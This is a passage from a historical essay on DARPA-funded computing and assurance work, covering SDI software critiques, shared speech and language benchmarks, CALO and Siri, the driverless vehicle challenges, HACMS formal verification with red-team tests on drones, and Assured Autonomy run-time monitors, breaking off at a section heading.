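- The designs that the panel had seen from SDI's contractors were not feasible, because they needed overly complex software and could not be adequately tested.

Earlier that year, *Science* had reported that SDI might need as many as 100 million lines of error-free code (quoted in Ralston, 1988, *Star Wars*). The panel did not expect anyone to find a way to write even 10 million such lines, and it wanted a design that could tolerate errors.

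The panel proposed making the parts of the system less dependent on one another. Small groups of satellites would do most of their work on their own, while central command kept control of the overall response. Tight coordination, such as preventing two satellites from shooting at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20 percent in the cases the panel considered, and it made the software much harder to test. With loosely connected groups, engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform.

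The panel compared this with how planners judged offensive missiles. If a type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could estimate how many missiles in a large force would succeed, because one missile's failure didn't normally cause another's.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose there are ten groups of satellites, each with a one in five chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the shared software misclassifies a new decoy as a warhead and disables the defense everywhere. The chance of total failure is then at least 5 percent, however many groups there are.

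The panel knew about shared errors and suggested having separate teams write different versions of the same program. It also wanted research on whether separate teams tend to make the same mistakes. But using separate teams is a poor answer to Parnas's objection about requirements, since every team would work from the same mistaken picture of Soviet decoys.

Parnas and the panel disagreed partly about how good the defense had to be. Parnas judged it against Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which required extremely high confidence. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. It thought a later version could be effective enough that no Soviet planner could count on an attack succeeding, a standard that a system might meet while falling far short of Reagan's goal.

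### Computer security and program verification

The government funded software assurance in these years, but much of the work on formal verification was meant to protect secrets. In August 1983, two months before DARPA published its Strategic Computing plan, a Defense Department center run by the National Security Agency issued the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book after its cover. It set out seven classes of security, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest), and the center's staff evaluated commercial products against them.

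A system in class C2 had to keep records of what individual users did. Systems in B1 and above also had to label information by secrecy level and restrict access according to those labels. For A1, the top class, developers had to write a formal specification of the design and show that it was consistent with a model of the security policy, using mathematical proof where the available tools allowed. They only had to argue informally that the finished code matched the specification, so A1 did not require a proof of the program itself.

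The Orange Book created demand for verification, because a company that wanted the top rating had a reason to use proof tools. The security agency supported such tools, including Gypsy, from the University of Texas. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor was the first product to earn that rating.

In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to rebuild an existing real-time program to find out whether academic methods worked on real military software. His team wrote complete requirements and a precise specification for each part. The laboratories expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. Parnas wrote that it had not yet shown that the methods produced reliable code within the limits of the computer's speed and memory.

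DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing included neither kind of work. The Orange Book would have offered limited help anyway, because it dealt mainly with who could see or change information. An expert system with an A1 rating could have kept its data secret and still given a pilot bad advice. Proving that a system follows a rule requires stating the rule precisely, which is much easier for who may read a file than for what counts as good advice in combat.

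SDI came a little closer to using this work. The Eastport Study Group suggested proofs for the code that would release weapons and protect communications, as long as that code was simple enough. But the group thought software researchers were perhaps too concerned with mathematical rigor, and put more emphasis on simulation and programs that check themselves as they run.

### Effects on budgets and requirements

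There is little sign that the critics changed Strategic Computing. DARPA had already planned the program's 1985 budget increase in 1983, and the later cuts had other causes. In 1991, the Pilot's Associate still lacked the verification methods it needed. As a nonprofit, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had ruled out lobbying for specific legislation, which limited its ability to influence the budget.

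The critics may have had more influence on SDI. The Eastport panel made testability one of its three basic criteria for a design, alongside performance and cost, and thanked Parnas in its report. SDI's managers agreed in a 1986 memorandum that battle management could prove the hardest part of the system. But they said they already held this view, and an earlier official study had warned against designing the weapons first and adding the software later. Parnas probably made these concerns harder to ignore, but he was not the first to raise them. The government never built the system, so neither side's predictions about it were ever tested.

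The critics also weren't asking for more safeguard funding. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought the arms race was a political problem that no technology would solve. Some of Parnas's colleagues had told him that SDI's software was impossible but that the program should continue because it might fund good research. He rejected this, partly because he thought most of the officials who chose military research projects were poorly qualified to judge them. He also thought the country was already spending more on software research than researchers could use well.

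## Shared tests for speech and language systems

According to the Good Science Project, speech research was Strategic Computing's main success in AI and aimed to recognize, in real time, 10,000 words in an office and 500 words in a noisy place such as a fighter cockpit. Cockpit noise could reach 115 decibels, and the pilot would be speaking through a mask. An intermediate goal was a 1,000-word vocabulary by fiscal 1988. In 1987, Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy, and the research company BBN had a similar one.

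A speech recognizer's measured accuracy depends heavily on who is speaking, what they say and how noisy the room is, so two laboratories that both report 90 percent may have systems of very different quality. DARPA dealt with this by having the teams it funded take the same test.

### The common task method

DARPA also had a political reason to want credible tests. In 1966 a committee chaired by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a published letter, writing, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. According to Liberman's 2010 obituary *Fred Jelinek*, most American speech researchers then either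 left the field or kept to small problems, such as recognizing single words from one known speaker. DARPA's program of 1971 to 1976 was an exception.

Starting in 1972, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM compared different speech recognition programs on a fixed set of recordings, using a score that a computer could calculate. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech research program at DARPA in 1986, adopted this approach and extended it to competition between research groups. Under what became known as the common task method, every group received the same task, the same training and testing material, and the same scoring rule, all set in advance.

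The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, helped run the tests. In *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, Pallett describes the June 1988 round, which used the same recordings to test systems trained on a particular speaker and systems meant to work for anyone.

Liberman thinks DARPA at first mainly wanted to convince skeptics that the new program would avoid glamour and deceit. Church and Hestness (2019) go further in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* and argue that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time. If they are right, the realistic alternative to test-driven research was very little research.

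Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the method made it easier for newcomers to join, because DARPA supplied a well-defined problem and the data. Small, steady improvements in the scores also helped managers defend their budgets for decades, even before the technology produced a hit product. In 1989 IBM also donated a large collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French, and in 1992 the Linguistic Data Consortium opened to distribute such material. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, by Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, explains that a shortage of shareable data had been holding the field back.

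### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition compares the system's transcript with what the speaker actually said:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a traveler says "show me the morning flights to Boston" and the system produces "show me morning flights to Austin now". It has deleted "the", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and inserted "now". That is three errors for seven spoken words, or a word error rate of about 43 percent.

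Published error rates fell unevenly because the tests became harder. By the winter of 1992–93, DARPA was testing systems on material from the *Wall Street Journal*, with vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words. The larger vocabularies were well past Strategic Computing's 10,000-word goal. Later tests used news broadcasts and telephone conversations. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on English broadcasts fell from 16.2 percent in 1997 to 13.5 percent in 1998, although differences between the two years' recordings may explain part of the fall. When systems had to finish in less than ten times the length of the recording, a limit still much too slow for a pilot, the best result in 1998 was 16.1 percent.

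By the late 2010s, several companies were reporting error rates on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, that were within the range of disagreement between human transcribers. Church and Hestness caution against concluding that the machines were as good as people. When two people disagree about a word, both answers may be reasonable, but computers also make mistakes that no person would make.

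### Why the scores favored statistical methods

Jelinek's group treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given a sound A, the system looks for the sequence of words W that is most probable. By Bayes' rule, this is the sequence with the largest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that a person saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2011) describes how such a system can estimate the next word from the three or more words before it. If a sound fits "morning flights" and "morning fights" about equally well, the system chooses "flights" because that word follows "morning" far more often in ordinary text.

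A statistical system can improve when researchers give it more recordings and text, even if nobody understands its individual mistakes. A team that wrote rules by hand had to diagnose each failure before fixing it. Automatic scoring made this difference matter more, because researchers could try a change and quickly see whether it helped. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of AI tests, calls this "hill climbing". The shared data probably helped the statistical teams most, because their methods depended on it.

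The field did move toward statistical methods. When Kenneth Church, later a leading advocate of these methods, was a student at MIT in the late 1970s, one of his professors used to say, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." In 2001, Sparck Jones reported in *Automatic language and information processing* that speech researchers had converged on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Document search researchers had also settled on statistical methods.

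*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's tests with helping to move AI from hand-written rules to machine learning. The timing is consistent with this, but IBM had begun making this change in 1972 and faster computers also helped, so DARPA probably sped up the change rather than started it.

The tests didn't help every method that learns from data. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers. Some complained that funders neglected ideas that did not score well immediately. Their main example was neural networks, which languished until about 2011. Nearly all speech and language systems now use neural networks, so if these researchers are right, the tests delayed the most important method in the field.

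### Information extraction and text retrieval

DARPA and a Navy laboratory used the same approach for information extraction, which means finding specified facts in a text and entering them in a form. The Message Understanding Conferences began in 1987, and groups could attend only if they submitted a system for testing. The first texts were naval messages. In 1991 the organizers switched to news reports of terrorism in Latin America, and the form had 18 slots for details such as the type of event and its location.

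Grishman and Sundheim, in *Message Understanding Conference*, give the two main scores:

recall = slots filled correctly / slots in the answer key

precision = slots filled correctly / all slots the system filled

If the answer key has 100 slots and a system fills 80 of them, 60 correctly, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 75 percent.

The 1993 test covered business joint ventures and the manufacture of electronic circuits, in English and Japanese. The joint venture form alone had 47 slots and more than 40 pages of instructions. The best system reached 57 percent recall and 64 percent precision. Most teams had spent six months adapting their software, and much of that work was useless for any other subject. The systems also tended to match local patterns of words without much analysis of what a passage meant. Teams could therefore raise their extraction scores with shortcuts that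 suited the task, whether or not those shortcuts were statistical.

DARPA called a meeting that December to fix these problems. For the next test, in 1995, teams learned the subject of the main extraction task only four weeks before they received the test texts. The planners also wanted to test deeper understanding in three ways, by having systems identify phrases that referred to the same thing, choose the right dictionary sense of each word, and work out the grammatical relations within each sentence. Volunteers had trouble writing answer keys for all three tests, and the organizers kept only the first. Finding the names of people, organizations and places was much easier. Most teams scored above 90 percent on both measures when they did this with *Wall Street Journal* articles, and developers soon turned a couple of the systems into commercial products.

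In text retrieval, a system searches a collection for documents relevant to a request. NIST and DARPA started the Text Retrieval Conferences in 1992, but retrieval researchers had been sharing test collections since the 1960s, so DARPA mainly added scale. People judged which documents were relevant, usually after the systems had run, and the organizers calculated recall and precision from those judgments. By 2001 precision had leveled off at 30 to 40 percent in ordinary conditions, according to Sparck Jones. It could reach only about 50 percent even with extensive manual work on the queries.

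Sparck Jones, who had helped found the field, thought researchers had become obsessed with small percentage gains. She gave the example of a search that returns a useful article on laser printing and, five places further down, another with nearly the same content. Both count fully toward the score, though the second adds almost nothing new for the reader.

### What the scores left out

Teams ran their systems on the same test under fixed rules, so sponsors could compare the systems' average accuracy, and a team could not hide a weak system behind a well-rehearsed demonstration.

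But word error rate gives every mistake equal weight. In the earlier example, dropping "the" counts as much as an error that sends the traveler to Austin. The measure also penalizes harmless errors. Sparck Jones pointed out that a travel system that mishears part of a request can ask a follow-up question and reach the same answer in the same number of turns. DARPA's speech program of the 1970s may have come closer to measuring consequences. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an anonymous online history, describes a "semantic error" score based on whether a misunderstanding would lead to the wrong action. Recall and precision do separate missing facts from false ones, but they still give a wrong date the same weight as a wrong culprit.

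Some evaluations did measure performance on unfamiliar material. The 1995 extraction test was partly meant to do this, although developers had four weeks to adapt their systems. Jack Godfrey, who had helped create Switchboard, later noticed a large gap between scores on the standard tests and performance on sponsors' real tasks. Funding agencies responded by supporting work on new subjects, on languages with little data and on "surprise" languages. These efforts encourage teams to build systems that adapt well, which is different from building systems that warn users of likely errors on unfamiliar material.

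In 1996 NIST began testing systems that recognize individual speakers, and in 2006 it began testing systems that search recordings for particular words. Both abilities are useful for surveillance, and progress on either could help the police find a kidnapper or help a government monitor its critics. Misuse did not affect the scores, because a system's error rate is the same whoever uses it.

### Participants' regrets and later benchmarks

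Some senior researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues missed the "patient money" of earlier years, when DARPA grants came without required deliverables. One said DARPA used to fund wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics". Others welcomed the change, and one said common tests "really brought people together to exchange ideas".

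Church had wanted a place for statistical work in the field, and later complained that "now there is no longer much room for anything else." He and Hestness still prefer tests to what came before. They recall that in the boom years researchers would declare the problems in their last grant solved and ask for money to attack harder ones. They worry, though, that papers now report better numbers with less insight into how the systems work. In the conference slides *Where next?*, Hovy similarly complains that papers explain how to do something but not why it matters. The loss of insight is the more serious problem for assurance, because researchers who don't know why a system works will find it hard to predict when it will fail.

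Today's AI benchmarks descend largely from these tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the practice to Jelinek and Wayne, though the engineer Bill Highleyman had outlined many of the same principles in 1959 in his work on handwriting recognition. DARPA's speech program also produced TIMIT, a set of recordings that became an influential benchmark. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), using a shared dataset as a test then became central to machine learning, including the recent progress in deep learning. Researchers now publish their own datasets, often with a leaderboard that ranks systems by score. Later DARPA programs publicly scored defenses against attacks on AI models. DARPA adopted shared tests partly to keep hype out of the field, but Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, warn that chasing the top score could encourage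 exaggerated claims of superhuman performance.

### CALO and Siri

In the 2000s DARPA applied yearly testing to a much broader goal. Its Personalized Assistant that Learns program was meant to produce software that could reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain itself and cope with surprises. In July 2003 the agency announced the first phase of two five-year contracts (DARPA 2003). Carnegie Mellon received $7 million for an assistant that would help managers with email, meetings and allocating office space. SRI International, a research institute in California, received $22 million for a more ambitious assistant called CALO. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the whole CALO project at $150 million, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions.

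The researchers tested CALO every year to measure how much learning improved its performance, according to paper abstracts collected by Meta-Guide. They also evaluated its meeting scheduler in the second, third and fourth years. This was a sensible test of the program's main idea, but an assistant can get better at scheduling meetings and still learn habits its user dislikes or reveal a private calendar to the wrong person.

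DARPA said that researchers would use the assistant software themselves during development to make sure it met requirements "including privacy, security, and trust". People who rely on an assistant for their own email have a good reason to fix anything alarming. But the researchers were also experts who understood the software and wanted it to succeed, so they were poor stand-ins for ordinary users or for someone trying to trick it. DARPA's announcement included no measure of privacy, security or trust, whereas the teams knew that the software's learning would be tested every year.

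SRI spun off a company, Siri, in 2007 to turn the technology into a consumer product. According to SRI's *Siri*, the company raised $24 million from investors, Apple bought it in April 2010, and Siri became part of the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The project had also drawn on joint work with EPFL, a Swiss technical university.

When a journalist suggested that $150 million was a lot for taxpayers to spend on technology that now belonged to Apple, SRI's Norman Winarsky disputed the premise, arguing that acquisitions were a natural result of the way SRI creates companies (Xconomy, *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple*, 2010). The case that Siri would not have been built without public funding is fairly strong, since DARPA had paid for several years of research before private investors contributed. The case is weaker for voice assistants in general, which other companies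 might well have built without CALO.

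## Self-driving vehicle contests and the safety assurance programs that followed

In 2003, the year CALO began, DARPA also invited teams to race driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. Congress had set the armed services a goal of making one-third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. It had also authorized DARPA to award cash prizes, which could attract people who had never worked for the agency.

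### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed a 142-mile route fastest, within a ten-hour limit. On March 13, 2004, 15 vehicles attempted it. Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, about 7 miles, before it took a hairpin turn too fast.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. Its report to Congress (DARPA, 2006) lists 195 applications, up from 106 the first time. Officials watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams, tested 43 vehicles at a speedway and chose 23 for the race. They revealed the 132-mile route only two hours before the start. By contrast, the planners of the Autonomous Land Vehicle had picked cross-country routes free of obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

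Five vehicles completed the course. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. The first four averaged between 17.5 and 19.1 miles per hour. The fifth, a large truck named TerraMax, averaged 10.2 and took about 13 hours, which was over the time limit. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

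Every vehicle was mechanically able to finish, so DARPA considered the race mostly a contest between software teams. It gave much of the credit to software that had learned from repeated exposure what passable ground looked like in its sensor data. Running the race cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the prize.

### The Urban Challenge of 2007

The third contest took place on the streets of a former Air Force base in Victorville, California. DARPA (2006) announced that vehicles would have to cover 60 miles in under six hours, obey traffic laws, merge into moving traffic and cross busy intersections. First prize was again $2 million. According to The Future of Things, DARPA also gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to develop their vehicles. This funding made the contest partly an ordinary research program.

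DARPA received 89 applications, invited 35 teams to an eight-day qualifying event and let 11 into the final on November 3, which six finished. Stanford's new car, Junior, crossed the line first, a minute ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Boss. But the cars had started one at a time, and officials gave first place to Boss after reviewing the cars' run times and traffic violations overnight.

### What the rules rewarded

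The desert races rewarded speed within limits. Under DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for 2004, judges could disqualify a vehicle for leaving the marked corridor or exceeding a speed limit, and DARPA would not accept designs that crushed whatever was in the way. Within those limits, a vehicle that slowed down whenever its sensor data was unclear could lose the prize to one that kept going and happened to have a clear path.

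The Urban Challenge came closer to measuring safe behavior. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists the abilities that officials would evaluate, including staying in lane, stopping at stop lines, keeping a minimum following distance and avoiding collisions. Bad driving now lowered a team's score, but a good score could not show that a vehicle was safe enough for public roads. The six finishers together drove only about 360 miles, while American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for every traffic death.

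DARPA took responsibility for safety on the course and supplied a radio-controlled emergency stop for each vehicle. One setting halted the vehicle but left it ready to continue, and the other shut it down. Vehicles also had flashing lights and a loud alarm, and DARPA staff followed each one in a truck with a stop switch. For the 2007 contest, each team had to demonstrate an emergency stop in its application video, according to *2007 Urban Challenge* by PAVE, Princeton's team. In the final, professional drivers provided the traffic in 30 Ford Taurus sedans fitted with safety cages and racing seats.

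These precautions kept people safe. Driverless vehicles hit only one traffic car in eight days of qualifying. In the final, the Cornell and MIT vehicles bumped sides at low speed, and officials stopped TerraMax moments before it would have driven into a building. A vehicle on an ordinary street has no official following it, so it has to detect such trouble itself, but the emergency stop system gave teams no reason to develop that ability.

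DARPA asked teams for technical papers describing their vehicles' design and testing plan, and it inspected the vehicles, but it did not ask teams to prove that their vehicles would behave safely or to estimate how often they would fail. DARPA stated in its 2004 rules that, despite these checks, it "makes no representation as to the safety of any Vehicle". Some teams tested thoroughly anyway. Stanford had a separate testing group and drove its vehicle, Stanley, for many hundreds of miles before the race.

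Requiring a safety case in 2004 would have made little sense for a vehicle that broke down after 7 miles. The omission was harder to defend in 2007, because DARPA had told Congress the year before that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge". It could have awarded part of the prize for evidence of safe operation.

### From the contests to companies

The contests helped create the self-driving car industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, joined him and later ran the project, which became the company Waymo. Team DAD, a small California entrant, built a rotating laser sensor in 2005. The builders' company, Velodyne, sold a later version to other teams, and five of the six finishers in 2007 used it.

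The military gained less from the contests. Oshkosh, the maker of TerraMax, demonstrated a driverless Army cargo truck in January 2006 and later developed a vehicle for the Marine Corps. DARPA's ten-year retrospective (2014) gave that vehicle and a Marine Corps project at TORC Robotics as its examples of military work. The TORC project was still in development a year before Congress's deadline for the one-third goal, which the armed services missed by a wide margin.

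The contests probably brought the industry forward by some years, though DARPA admitted in the same retrospective that their effects are hard to quantify. Of the 195 applicants in 2005, 160 were new, and the longest distance driven rose from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months. But cheaper computers and better sensors would have improved driverless vehicles without a race, and Carnegie Mellon had been building them since the 1980s.

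### HACMS and provably secure vehicle software

DARPA's first big vehicle assurance program after the races dealt with hacking rather than bad driving. By 2011, the computer scientists Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage had taken over a car without touching it. One of their methods was a song file that played normally on a computer but triggered a bug in the car's CD player that let them run their own code. The DARPA program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), ran from August 2012 to 2017. Its managers wanted to find out whether formal verification could rule out whole classes of such bugs.

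Three decades earlier, David Parnas had seen proofs only for programs well under 500 lines long. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed HACMS at different times, describe two advances since then in *The HACMS program* (2017). Proof tools depend heavily on software that searches for a way to make a long logical formula true, and this software had become much faster. On the same computer, the best from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. Researchers had also finished two large verified programs, the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler, without which DARPA would have had little reason to think HACMS could succeed.

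The program's Air Team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes how the team built the software.

Engineers first wrote a precise model of the system that listed its parts and which ones could communicate. They then wrote contracts for the parts, stating what each part assumed about its inputs and guaranteed about its outputs. A tool checked whether these guarantees together implied the properties the whole system needed. For example, the radio software might guarantee that it passes on only authenticated commands, and the navigation software might assume that all the commands it receives are authenticated. If a designer also lets the camera software send commands to navigation, the proof fails, and the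 tool produces an example of what could go wrong.

The engineers then wrote many of the parts in Ivory, a language that leaves out the C features that cause many security bugs. In C, a programmer can accidentally let a long message overwrite neighboring memory, and an attacker can use that to insert instructions. Ivory prevents this mistake. Its compiler generates C code, so the result still runs on standard hardware.

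The seL4 kernel kept the parts separate. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the computer, so a bug there can defeat every other protection. Researchers in Australia had proved that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code do exactly what its specification requires. They had also proved that it can prevent programs in one partition of the computer from affecting those in another, except through channels the designer has approved.

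Finally, a build tool generated the connecting code and the operating system settings directly from the model. This reduced the risk that engineers would analyze one design and build a slightly different one.

Separation was essential because proof took so much work. The seL4 team needed about 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 lines for every line of code. At the same rate, proving the 87,000 lines of software on Little Bird's original mission computer would have taken about 96 person-years. Because seL4 could isolate untrusted software, the Air Team could leave much of it unverified.

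### Attacks on the quadcopter and the helicopter

DARPA paid a separate red team of professional hackers, led by Draper Laboratory, to attack the vehicles. The hackers had the documentation and source code, and six weeks for each main test. They broke into every original vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and took control. They compromised the helicopter within an hour.

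After 16 months, the Air Team delivered a quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The hackers spent six weeks trying to disrupt it by radio and failed. In the next phase, DARPA gave them full control of a partition that ran Linux and the camera software. They could destroy the camera software but could not get out of the partition or affect the flight.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers repeated this test while the helicopter was flying with two pilots on board. They failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew. In later tests, the helicopter also withstood an infected USB device and camera software that someone had supposedly tampered with before delivery.

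These tests provided much better evidence of safe behavior than the races had. The attackers were trying to make the vehicle fail, they knew how it worked, and DARPA gave them more access after each round.

### What HACMS proved and what it assumed

For the quadcopter, the Air Team proved three main properties:

- The software is memory safe, so attacks that depend on corrupting memory will not work.
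- The vehicle discards any message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
- A valid message that reaches the vehicle will eventually affect the motors.

The last property does not cover jamming, because a jammed message never arrives. The proofs also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle, and that every command from an authorized user was legitimate, even an order to crash. On the helicopter, the flight computer used a commercial operating system that nobody had verified, and the team had not verified most of the build tool.

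Darren Cofer, who worked on the project at Rockwell Collins, made a stronger claim about the results. He said his team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), was more qualified. It praised an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack but found that vulnerabilities remained. The hackers got an air vehicle to violate its geofence, the boundary it was meant to stay inside. They were also able to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its specification poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. DARPA had excluded many aspects of communications security from the program, so weaknesses remained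 there. Engineers who weren't experts in the tools sometimes thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

Cofer and colleagues limit their claim to the parts of the aircraft that the team had rebuilt, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. But the ground vehicle's crash is a good example of Parnas's 1985 objection about mistaken specifications.

HACMS proved very little about AI. The camera software that recognized objects was one of the unverified parts. The kernel could stop that software from taking over the flight controls, but nobody proved that the software would recognize objects correctly. If the aircraft had depended on the camera to avoid obstacles, it could have hit one without violating any of the three properties.

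The Air Team's part of the program cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. DARPA did not pay for the original seL4 proof, so its contribution was mainly to show that engineers could build a flying vehicle around seL4. This demonstration was worth paying for because a company had little reason to rebuild a working aircraft's software before customers demanded it. Boeing's engineers did the work on the helicopter themselves, which is good evidence that people outside a research group could use the methods.

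DARPA later used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, paid for a follow-on program called CASE, and in 2023 named HACMS its most impactful program from ten years earlier. HACMS also became a model for Britain's Safeguarded AI program. Fisher and colleagues had hoped that military contracts would require proofs of correctness, which would have given companies a reason to develop the expertise. Without such a requirement, they expected full proofs to remain too expensive for many industries.

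### Assured Autonomy and continual assurance

In August 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program for vehicles with components, such as neural networks, that learn their behavior from training data. Its program manager, Sandeep Neema, said that existing safety standards were mostly written for systems that had a person in control and stopped changing once they were in use.

Testers could instead try to show by driving that an autonomous vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. DARPA (2017) said this could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. If fatal crashes occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r, testers need this chance to be no more than 5 percent, so rn has to be at least about 3. For a rate of one per 100 million miles, they would need to drive about 300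 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to do this, and a major software update could make the earlier miles much less relevant.

The testing problem is worse for aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) warns that traditional verification of an autonomous control system could require hundreds of billions of test hours. Even 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need more than a thousand years to log 100 billion hours.

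DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the program's approach as "continual assurance". Developers provide provisional evidence at design time that a system is safe and works correctly. They then keep monitoring, updating and evaluating that evidence in operation, as the system and its surroundings change.

**Verification at design time.** Vanderbilt University's team tried to prove that when a network's inputs stay within one range, its outputs stay within another. Other teams searched for failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to follow a runway's centerline. They described runway scenarios in a programming language, ran them in a flight simulator and looked for ones in which the aircraft misbehaved. Retraining the network on what they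 found eliminated several kinds of failure, but this kind of search cannot prove that none are left.

**Monitors at run time.** A network's test results are only informative about situations that resemble the test data, so the vehicle needs to notice when they no longer apply. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes monitors based largely on a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction. In the basic version, developers set aside n ordinary examples and give each a score for how unusual it is. When a new image arrives, the monitor counts the examples that are at least as unusual, k, and calculates

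p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If only 4 of 999 examples are at least as unusual as the new image, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the developers have set the alarm threshold at 0.01, the monitor warns that the network's output may be unreliable.

The alarm level is hard to choose because a lower level means fewer false alarms but more missed problems. At 0.01, about one ordinary image in 100 sets off a false alarm, so a camera taking ten images a second would cause one every ten seconds on average. Vanderbilt's team wanted very low rates of both false alarms and missed problems.

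An alarm also has to trigger a response. In run-time assurance, a simpler system takes over when the main controller is about to do something dangerous. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from hitting the ground. The main controller is a human pilot, and software with no learned parts monitors the aircraft and briefly takes control if a crash is imminent. The same design works with a neural network in the pilot's place, because the backup doesn't need information about how the main controller makes decisions.

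An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, in which smaller claims and evidence support each larger claim. For a taxiing aircraft, the main claim might be that it stays on the runway. That claim depends on the network estimating the aircraft's position accurately, and the evidence for this accuracy is test results from clear weather. In fog, those results no longer support the claim that the position estimate is accurate. An assurance case that updates would lower the confidence assigned to the estimate, and the aircraft could slow down or stop.

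The assurance case needs numbers for this. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which DARPA funded under the program, develops measures of confidence in learned components, using a taxiing aircraft as its example. These measures are only as reliable as the statistical model behind them, and a model built from past data may be least accurate in unfamiliar conditions, where accuracy matters most.

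### Demonstrations in 2020 and later

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first results after 18 months of work. The researchers had tested their tools on an aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle.

The aircraft test showed most clearly how a monitor could help. Boeing's small test aircraft taxied along an airfield while a monitor checked its camera images. The aircraft steered around obstacles the monitor detected, and when something obscured the camera, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.

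HRL Laboratories used a learned component on the ground vehicle, a Polaris MRZR, to separate laser measurements of the ground from those of obstacles. HRL had verified that the component had certain mathematical properties. The undersea vehicle inspected equipment on the seafloor without a prior map, and did work in one mission that would normally take several.

DARPA said that the HRL method performed significantly better than a baseline system and that the undersea vehicle finished much faster. But its account includes no counts of test runs, missed obstacles or false alarms. The tests show that the tools can work on real vehicles but provide little evidence of how reliable they are. Neema said the technology needed important further work before real-world use.

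The work continued with aircraft. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test of a collision avoidance neural network with run-time assurance, by a group that included Cofer. Assured Autonomy thus drew on some of the same people as HACMS, and on similar ideas.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

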